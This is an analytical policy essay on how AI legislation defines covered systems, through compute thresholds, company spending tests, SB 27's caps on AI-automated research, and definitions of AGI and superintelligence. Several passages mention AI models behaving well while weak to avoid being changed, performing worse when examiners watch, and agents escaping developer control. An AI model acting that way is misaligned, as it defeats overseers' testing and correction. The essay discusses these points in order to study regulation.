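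Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta published. An inspector could check it against the hardware used. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that comes to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two results differ by about a sixth, which hardly matters when the thresholds in use are a factor of ten apart.

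### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 is above this threshold but below California's. The provider of a model above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no such risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) summarises these duties. The provider must also secure the model against theft and tampering.

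In California's SB 53, the duties to publish and report begin at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), no earlier American legislation had used a computing-power threshold to decide how advanced a model is. A company above the threshold that also meets the act's revenue test must publish a safety framework and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A developer whose models are all below the threshold has none of these duties, and no official can impose them. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the sponsors narrowed an earlier draft in response to opponents, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million.

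MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* traces the 10²⁶ threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which, according to Schuett and colleagues, imposed reporting requirements on systems more advanced than any then in existence. Nobody had measured a jump in danger at that threshold. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws much like California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three together as a de facto national standard. A wrong guess about the technical route would therefore affect all three states.

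### What better algorithms do to a fixed number

A threshold in FLOP corresponds to the same capability over time only if that capability continues to require the same number of operations. The number falls every year because researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of two to six a year, with a central estimate of three. If algorithms improve k-fold a year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require 10²⁶/k³ in three years.

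| Yearly gain (k) | Cost after three years | Time until the cost falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.3 years |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement in training efficiency, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model next year with half the operations and have no obligations under California's law. At the central rate, the compute needed to train an equally capable model would fall below the threshold for the European presumption of systemic risk early in 2029.

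The same gains also help whoever has the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish an access effect, by which more developers can reach a given capability, from a performance effect, by which the richest developers reach new ones. A fixed threshold can therefore continue to cover the most capable models of the day while missing more and more models that match an earlier frontier. These misses matter more if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, because a later model that has the ability is just as dangerous even if it took less compute to train. They matter less if the worry is some unknown property of the most capable system in the world, because the threshold still covers roughly the right companies.

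AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's training-compute threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). At the central rate, that cut would offset a little over two years of progress.

### SB 1047 and DeepSeek

An earlier bill from the California Legislature, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test reassured small companies that the bill was not aimed at them. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting, among other things, that it ignored risks from smaller developers.

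Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so N in the formula is 37 billion. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, an eighteenth of the cost threshold. In January 2025 it published R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On mathematics and programming, R1 roughly matched o1, then OpenAI's best released reasoning model.

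The price covers the final run at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of hardware. But SB 1047 also used the cost of the training run, so the low figure was the relevant one. Had the governor signed the bill, a model close to the frontier would have fallen below both of its thresholds within months, whether or not California could have enforced the law against a company in Hangzhou. The episode shows how quickly a cost threshold can stop tracking the capability it is meant to represent, though it does not show that R1 was dangerous.

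### Routes around the training run

V3 was built by the usual route, but more efficiently. Other ways of making a system more capable depend less on pre-training, the large initial training run, and each affects a compute threshold differently.

A model can perform better without more training if it uses more computing when it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning first, or answer many times and take the most common result. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, solved 71% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition when it answered once and 86.7% when researchers took the most common of 64 answers. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) reports a smaller gain on the same competition, from 50% to 57%, after adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

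Adding this computing to the legal total would be difficult because users decide how much to spend after the model is on sale. The expense limits who benefits, since 64 answers cost 64 times as much as one. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord is more concerned about companies' internal use, where they could run a model at great expense and train its successor on the results before outsiders have seen either model.

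In reinforcement learning after pre-training, the model attempts problems and the developer rewards correct answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began this stage at 15.6% on the mathematics competition and ended at 71%. According to DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*, the stage took 101,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for V3, so adding under 4% to the chip time more than quadrupled the score. SB 53 counts the operations used in this stage, but they are too few to reflect the gain. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on this later stage. If developers keep enlarging the stage, it will eventually make up a large share of total training compute, and this gap between compute and ability will narrow.

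In **distillation**, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 samples, most of them written with R1's help. The resulting model scored 72.6% on the same competition, while reinforcement learning applied directly to a model of that size reached only 47%. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on just 1,000 examples, with reasoning from a Google model, in 26 minutes on 16 chips.

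Most of the computing behind a student model's ability was done to train its teacher, possibly at another company. The preamble to the AI Act counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but it does not mention the computing that trained the generator. Some American drafters have noticed the gap. The version of New York's RAISE Act passed by legislators in June 2025 covered students distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, and the Louisiana Senate's *SB 474* (2026) defines "knowledge distillation".

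**Open weights.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can modify it. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the 6ND formula, below both thresholds. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, even one above a threshold, generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than anyone needs to remove its safeguards.

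It is less clear how much capability such changes add. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model whose abilities the company had rated below its "High" risk level.

**AI-automated research.** In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on the company's Gemini models, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI assistance, suggests a much larger effect a year later. Faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling, so capability was rising faster relative to training compute, which is what the thresholds measure.

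Automated research is harder to allow for than the other routes because it changes k. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and after three years the capability that initially required 10²⁶ FLOP would require 1.4 × 10²³. This figure is only an illustration, because METR estimated overall progress, not k. But a legislature that sets a threshold from the historical value of k is assuming that the event it most wants to prepare for won't happen. Experiments and research agents also use a great deal of computing that isn't counted in any released model's training total.

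### What could replace the number

Capability tests are the obvious alternative, since they work for every route and measure something closer to what the law is meant to control. But they come late, because nobody can test a model until it exists. The result also depends on how the tester runs the model. If a law set its threshold at 80% on the mathematics competition, R1-Zero would score below it with one answer per problem and above it with 64. A company that wanted a low score could put less effort into getting the model to perform well, and models that can distinguish a test from real use add another source of error.

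A list of criteria gives officials more discretion than a compute threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP based on criteria such as its size, data, test results, and number of users. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with American bills, which tend to combine high compute thresholds with cost or revenue. With a list, officials could have designated DeepSeek's R1 if they had judged it capable enough, whatever its training cost. But developers cannot work out in advance whether they are covered, and the approach depends on an authority that understands the models well enough to use its discretion.

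Schuett and colleagues describe the same trade-off for regulation in general. Specific rules are easier to follow and enforce but go out of date, while broad principles adapt but take more work to apply. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge grows, on the assumption that companies know more about safety practices than regulators do. Their advice suits a law's duties better than its scope, because a company can work towards "adequate" safety while the standard is still developing, but it needs to know from the first day whether the law applies to it.

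A third approach applies the rules to companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering developers by their total spending on AI research and development, giving $1 billion a year as an example threshold. This test makes no assumption about which technique will work, and it covers experiments and internal models as well as products. Companies also already record their spending in their accounts. But the test assumes that advanced AI will come from big spenders, so it would miss a small team with a cheap method or a company able to spread its research across partners.

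### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. SB 27 uses a company-based test to regulate AI-automated research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its provisions in the most detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticise it at length.

The bill's main duties fall on a "very large frontier developer", a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past twelve months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

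From 1 April 2027, such a company could devote no more than a set percentage of its computing to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Suppose the cap is 40% and a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research. It must cut research to 40 units, but it can use 60 again once it has expanded to 150 units in total. Such a cap slows a company compared with having no cap, and gives it a reason to expand the rest of its business. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about it because of these caps.

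The other main provision is a waiting period after any change to a frontier model's weights. During this period, the company could train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. Each change to the weights restarts the wait, so a company that keeps updating a model could never use the latest version for these purposes. The proposal also leaves the length of the wait blank. If it were six months, at most two generations of models a year could each help build the next, however fast research became. Lifland and colleagues therefore expect the cap to have the stronger immediate effect and the waiting period to matter most once AI has fully automated research.

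Companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, how they allocate their computing power, and how much their staff believe AI speeds up the work. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. From July 2027 it could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* mentions independent verification of the monthly reports, but Lifland and colleagues point out that it would start only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them.

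Lifland and colleagues' biggest objection is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think a new model just under the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that the bill would allow after a wait of several months. This would not be true at the *International AI Safety Report*'s central rate of algorithmic progress, because six months of progress is equivalent to only about 1.7 (√3) times as much training compute, and the larger model might have had ten times as much. The loophole is serious if algorithms now improve much faster than that, or if small models gain a lot from distillation and reinforcement learning. The evidence on R1 makes the second possibility plausible. If the exemption for smaller models were removed, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, the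 bill would no longer depend on a guess about how capable those models are.

Other loopholes have less to do with algorithms. Only spending on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, which gives companies a reason to shift their research to smaller models. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's newest model without waiting, and their results might reach that developer. Each developer could also choose how it counts operations, within limits that favour companies with a wide mix of chips.

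Ordinary California statutes take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. For the bill to take effect in April 2027, it would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in both houses within three months of the session's real start on 4 January. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year at best. One of them gives May 2027 as a median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

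### Whether self-improvement can be regulated before anyone defines it

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises the more basic objection that a legislature cannot pause recursive self-improvement until it has defined it, which is hard to do. Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from an improvement to the process that produces further improvements, then asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results, would count as recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve is hard to classify because it is built on Gemini and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, but did so through a bounded improvement to one calculation.

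The objection is strong against a ban. On the day Becker introduced SB 27, California legislators announced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium needs a definition precise enough for an engineer to know which experiments to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. His proposal has the same problem, because someone would have to decide when self-improvement counted as full.

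SB 27 partly avoids this problem, because its two main limits do not require anyone to decide whether a loop of self-improvement exists. An inspector would check how much computing went to frontier research and when the company began using a model for it. AlphaEvolve's work would fall under the cap whether or not it counted as recursive. Regulators would still have difficulty interpreting "frontier AI research and development" and "materially improve", and Lifland and colleagues concede that the waiting period may be too vague to enforce. But deciding what counts as research is a familiar task. Tax authorities do it whenever a company claims a research credit, though there are many disputes.

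Lorica also doubts proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can do internal research, because ordinary customers' use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a lab's training systems. This is a good argument against treating the wait as a safety test. It is a weaker argument against SB 27's waiting period if its purpose is to slow the cycle down, since the delay would do that even if nobody learned anything about the model.

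### Compute as a first filter

Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to base a law on. The best answer comes from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which proposes that regulators use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what their developers have to do.

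In that role, a threshold can wrongly include many models without doing much harm. Their providers have to send a notice and perhaps run some tests, and the AI Act lets them contest the classification. Legislators can therefore set the number low, as the EU did and AB 1 would, without imposing the heaviest duties on everyone above it. The models it misses are a bigger problem. To cover them, the law needs either a power to designate smaller models or a test based on the company. SB 53 has neither, since its revenue test only adds duties for companies already above the compute threshold.

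Training compute is the only measure that gives a regulator a figure before training begins that it can later check against chip-hours. Legislators can also foresee the direction in which a compute threshold will err. As algorithms improve, it will miss more systems with a given capability, and estimates of k give a rough idea of how soon. A capability test can fail without any such warning if a model performs worse when examiners are watching.

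## What form they will take

Every law has to specify what it regulates, meaning the thing whose maker or user must meet the requirements. Drafters who base a law on training compute have already assumed that this thing will be a model, because training compute is a property of a model. Drafters dealing with advanced AI have at least five options.

Suppose a developer trains a model and a software firm builds it into a bookkeeping product. A builders' merchant buys the product and lets it run for three weeks as an *agent*, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. The agent bargains with the agents of forty suppliers and then pays a large invoice the merchant did not owe. Lawmakers could have tried to prevent this by regulating the model, the product, the agent, the group of agents or one of the companies. Each choice leads to different precautions and leaves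 different risks uncovered.

| Object of the rule | Precaution that suits it | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests before release | Abilities that tools, memory or other agents add later |
| Product | Instructions and limits on use | A product with no fixed use |
| Agent | Logs, spending limits and a way to stop it | Harm from many agents that each kept within their limits |
| Group of agents | Rules for dealing with one another, as on a stock exchange | A single powerful model inside one laboratory |
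| Company | Security, accounts and protection for whistleblowers | A system that no one company runs |

Whatever drafters choose to regulate, their wording will fit some cases badly. A rule is *over-inclusive* when it covers cases outside its purpose and *under-inclusive* when it misses cases within it. *Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that diners can eat in peace. The ban turns away a quiet guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. The restaurant's owner knows which animals are likely to turn up and can word the ban accordingly, but nobody drafting a law on advanced AI knows which kinds of system are likely to appear.

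### One agent, many services or a crowd

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most influential account of what advanced AI might look like in *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the book concerns a single agent that has its own goals, improves itself and gains a large enough lead to decide the future. While still weak, it might behave well to stop its developers from changing it. The law would have one system to regulate and one company to hold responsible, but duties that begin when a product goes on sale could come too late, since the dangerous period could pass entirely inside a laboratory. Tests of behaviour would also mean little if the agent had a reason to pass them. The book also describes another possible form, a "collective superintelligence" made up of many lesser minds.

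The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a different form in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). People build AI to do particular jobs within a budget and a deadline, and Drexler expected AI research to become one of those jobs. The result would be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of programs that design, translate or diagnose, including some that develop new services on request. Together they could do the work people expect of an AGI, though no single program would have general ability or long-term goals. A statute about AGI might then never apply, because no system would meet its definition. Rules based on each product's purpose would work well.

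The usual objection to Drexler is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that customers will prefer agents because a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower. Events since then have not matched either view. Developers mostly train a few general models, which Drexler did not expect, but they run many copies of each on separate jobs, which is little like a single agent with one plan.

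A third account starts from those many copies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general ability may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a group of agents with complementary skills and tools, none of which is an AGI. Anthropic described a small-scale example in June 2025. On its own test of research tasks, a lead model that divided the work among several copies of a smaller model scored 90% higher than the lead model working alone. Some of the gain came from using more tokens, since such groups use about fifteen times as many as an ordinary chat. But neither model had changed, so a regulator who tested each model separately would have found no new ability.

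Incident reports would also work poorly for a patchwork of interacting agents. Each developer sees only what its own agent did, and the agents may cause harm together even if each followed its instructions. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to regulate the setting in which agents interact, using controlled markets where agents have reputations and auditors can trace their transactions. Such markets would not address a dangerous agent that its developer uses only internally. Several forms of advanced AI could exist at once, so it is not enough for a legislature to plan for the most likely one.

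### How the EU AI Act came to have two objects

The European Union changed what the AI Act would regulate while the bill was in progress. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider had in mind. An annex listed high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and detecting lies for the police. The proposal defined AI broadly, but the definition had few consequences for systems outside the listed uses. *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* notes that some systems, such as autonomous weapons, met the definition but were outside the law's scope.

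Sorting AI systems by purpose makes sense for a product with only one, but a large language model has no particular purpose when its developer finishes it. The same model can be used to plan a menu or rank job applicants. Under the proposal, a firm that sold it for ranking applicants would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to document training data it had never seen, while the developer, who had the data, would have had no such duty.

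A compromise text from November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency of the Council, provided that selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the law. A year later the Council extended many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. It exempted any provider whose instructions ruled out all such uses, so a provider could have avoided most of the burden by adding a sentence to its manual. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a new category, the "foundation model", with separate duties for providers. France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding duties for these models that November, and the negotiators settled the matter in December.

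The final Act regulates both *general-purpose AI models* and *AI systems*. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An AI system is what people use. According to the preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The rules on high-risk purposes apply to systems. Providers of models have separate duties, which are heavier if the model poses "systemic risk". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples of models that are not general, such as one trained only to transcribe speech or play chess.

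Regulating the model solved the problem of the missing training data, because the developer now has to document the model for the firms that build on it. It also raised the question of when a changed model is a new model. According to the guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its original provider does to it after the large pre-training run, however much it improves. The one-third test for modified models applies only to changes by other companies. A provider that keeps improving a model it launched in July 2025 could therefore argue that all versions of it have until August 2027 to comply.

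California's SB 27 would adopt the opposite rule, restarting its waiting period after any change to a frontier model's weights. Neither rule depends on whether the change made the model more dangerous. In the US House of Representatives, a section-by-section summary of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "material modification" as a defined term, separate from "frontier model" and "frontier developer", so the drafters at least have to say openly which changes count as material.

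Agents are harder to classify under the AI Act, which does not define them, although the Commission may consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether to designate it as posing systemic risk. An agent counts as a system because it adds tools, memory and instructions to a model, and the Act still classifies systems largely by purpose. But a general assistant that books travel can also rank job applicants if its user asks it to. A user who changes a system's purpose in this way can legally become the provider of a high-risk system, so the duties could fall on a small employer that typed one sentence. General-purpose models caused much the same problem in 2021. The Act also has no separate category for harm that arises between different providers' agents.

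### The Audio Home Recording Act

An American copyright law had already run into trouble with a general-purpose machine. In the late 1980s, record companies feared that new digital tape recorders would let people make endless perfect copies of music. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to contain a circuit that prevented copies of copies, and required their makers to pay a royalty on each machine. The law applied to devices whose recording function was "designed or marketed for the primary purpose" of making private audio recordings.

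A personal computer has no such primary purpose. When the Rio, a portable music player, went on sale in 1998, the record industry sued its maker, Diamond Multimedia, and lost on appeal the following year. The Rio copied its music from a computer's hard drive, and the Act excluded recordings stored alongside computer programs. The record companies complained that this would let anyone escape the law by passing music through a computer, but the court replied that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

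In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as evidence that governments are bad at anticipating technology. They contrast it with the hands-off American approach to the early internet, which they think has aged better, and attribute the Act's failure to the advent of the personal computer. But computers were already common when the Act passed, and the drafters had deliberately exempted them. They did not foresee that small audio files, large hard drives and the internet would make the computer the main way of copying music. The example is therefore more a warning about exempting general-purpose technology than an argument against early laws in general.

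### Senator Sanders's ban

The European and American drafters were describing products that people could buy, whereas Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to define something that does not exist, in order to prohibit it. Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Casar announced their bill after a run of "breakout" incidents in which developers lost control of AI agents.

Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September 2026, proposed two tests for superintelligence. A system would qualify if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A statement from Sanders's office the same day used the stricter word "surpass" to compare systems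 with human intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The bill that the sponsors introduced on 23 September dropped "match". As Stan (2026) describes the text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system must now beat human performance in *most* domains or tasks.

Leading models already match people across a broad range of written work, so the summary's version could have outlawed them on the day the law took effect. The later version sets a higher threshold, but whether a model meets it still depends on whether "human" means a typical adult or a leading expert, and on how examiners divide the world into tasks. If they list 100 tasks and a model beats the typical adult at 50, it has not won most of them. If they then drop ten of the tasks it lost, it has won 50 out of 90 and counts as a superintelligence.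 Doker explains that a better list would not solve this problem, because intelligence is a set of many different skills and no single number can rank two minds that have different ones.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause that extends the bill beyond its main definition to "precursor characteristics", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include deceiving people and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

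Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. By its sponsors' own standard, however, the bill is over-inclusive. It would ban a model that a group of hospitals uses to design drugs if the model could also write machine-learning code well enough to speed up AI research greatly, even if the hospitals never used it for that purpose.

In a hypothetical case, several hundred services from different firms together set prices, place orders, hire staff and move money for most of an economy. None of them outperforms people in most domains or has a listed trait, but people can no longer run the economy without them or easily overrule them. The bill would probably miss this loss of control because no single system planned it.

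Reason, a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for the bill, mainly objects that the precursor clause already covers today's leading models. Its reading nevertheless follows from the bill's wording, and in September the sponsors themselves said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors could answer that they want to stop the leading models anyway, and a separate part of the bill does pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. But the pause is temporary. Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, companies could apply for a charter to build advanced AI, while the ban on precursor traits would remain. If the leading models already have a banned trait, the department could license few of them.

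### "Super intelligence" in the federal government

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the White House's renaming order applied almost the same word as the bill to nearly everything, but did not change the legal definition. Roll Call reports that President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the week before that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

The main US federal definition of AI, from 2020, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter meets this definition, so an official asked to list an agency's "super intelligence" would have to include it. An agent that got its goals from another AI system might not meet it, because no human defined its objectives. Patchwork AGI could consist largely of such agents. The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the same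 phrase, but the final Act replaced it with "explicit or implicit objectives".

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, have also tried to define AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft, its largest investor, but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. The exclusion was meant to keep such an important technology out of one company's commercial control.

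The charter's wording would cover a system that does most routine office jobs cheaply and without supervision but never has a new idea. A system far better than any human scientist or hacker but useless at everything else would be more dangerous to hand over, yet the wording would exclude it. The clause also left the decision to a party that would gain from it.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems were capable of earning the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check such a figure, but it measures earning power rather than general ability. A popular chatbot with advertisements could pass the test, while an automated researcher that its owner never sold might have no profits to show.

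An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and let Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI came first. In April 2026 the companies also fixed OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments until 2030, regardless of its technical progress. Most of the terms that had depended on the definition of AGI now depended on dates. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. Under the original contract, his remark could have started a dispute over Microsoft's licence.

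This offers legislators limited guidance. Companies can replace an undefinable event with a date because they are dividing money. A safety law that took effect on a fixed date would instead have to rely on a forecast of when advanced AI systems will arrive.

### Better ways to write the definition

Defining AI systems by their effects, as the term "transformative AI" does, avoids guessing what form they will take, but such a definition cannot support duties that apply before release. It suits Winter and Bullock's proposal because nobody has to know in advance whether a given system qualifies. Under the proposal, governments would hire experts and gather information, and companies would face only negligible burdens.

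A definition by function names what a system can do, such as work unsupervised for a week or break into a protected network. It can cover a model, an agent or a group if the law refers to "a system or combination of systems". Its breadth depends heavily on whether the drafters join the functions with "and" or "or". The Sanders bill uses "or", so any one of them is enough. An earlier Senate bill on testing AI, S. 2938 of 2025, is closer to "and". According to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill associates superintelligence with systems that operate alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control.

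A rough calculation shows how much the small words in a law matter. Suppose a law lists six traits, and each leading model has a 30% chance of showing each trait, independently of the others.

| Traits required | Share of models covered |
|---|---|
| At least one | 88% (1 − 0.7⁶) |
| At least two | 58% |
| At least three | 26% |
| All six | 0.07% (0.3⁶) |

A definition that requires all of the listed traits would cover fewer systems than one that requires any of them. Real traits tend to occur together, which would narrow the difference, but the choice between "all" and "any" would still affect coverage more than most of the disputed changes to the wording of each trait. Requiring two or three traits is a reasonable compromise for a licensing scheme, but it is less suitable where one ability, such as designing a pathogen, is dangerous enough by itself.

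Technology-neutral wording makes new AI techniques less likely to fall outside a law. The EU's 2021 proposal defined AI partly through a list of techniques, which included "statistical approaches" and so could have covered ordinary data analysis. The final Act replaces the list with a criterion that a system infers from its input how to generate outputs. But the Act is still written for a bounded system with an identifiable provider, so it may not fit AI that takes another form.

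Legislators can also leave the definition to an agency, which can revise it faster. According to Congress Docket, S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, subject to approval by Congress. Requiring approval makes revision somewhat slower but preserves democratic control. American courts also limit how much a legislature may delegate. Companies would have to plan around a definition that could change after they had invested.

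How vague a definition can be depends on the consequences for those it covers. According to BillTrack50's summary, another Senate bill from 2025, S. 2604, described AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. That is as vague as anything in the Sanders summary, but the bill only concerned a committee that would study AGI's implications for defence until the end of 2027. If the committee studied the wrong system, the result would be some wasted time. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties under the Sanders bill reach 20 years in prison in some cases, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

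Even a civil penalty can deter harmless work if its scope is unclear. A company will go ahead with a project only if the project is worth more than the expected cost of falling under the law. With a 2% chance of a $1 billion cost, it will abandon anything worth less than $20 million. Most of the abandoned projects would have been legal. Large developers can pay lawyers to reduce the uncertainty, but a university or a hobbyist who has downloaded an open model usually can't. The Sanders bill would apply to possession too.

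The best available approach is probably to define the regulated systems by function, include combinations of systems, let an agency update the definition, and reserve criminal penalties for the clearest cases. The agency should also have to rule in advance on whether a system is covered. Under American medicines law, a company that doesn't know whether its product is a drug or a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration, and if the agency doesn't answer within 60 days, the company's own recommendation stands. An AI agency would have to be at least as quick. At METR's latest rate, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete grows by almost half in 60 days, so a slower ruling might describe a system that its developer had already replaced.

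## What good and harm they would do

Once a definition has settled which systems a law covers, legislators have to decide how much to demand of the people who build and use them. Safety regulation usually ties that decision to a formula:

expected harm = likelihood × severity

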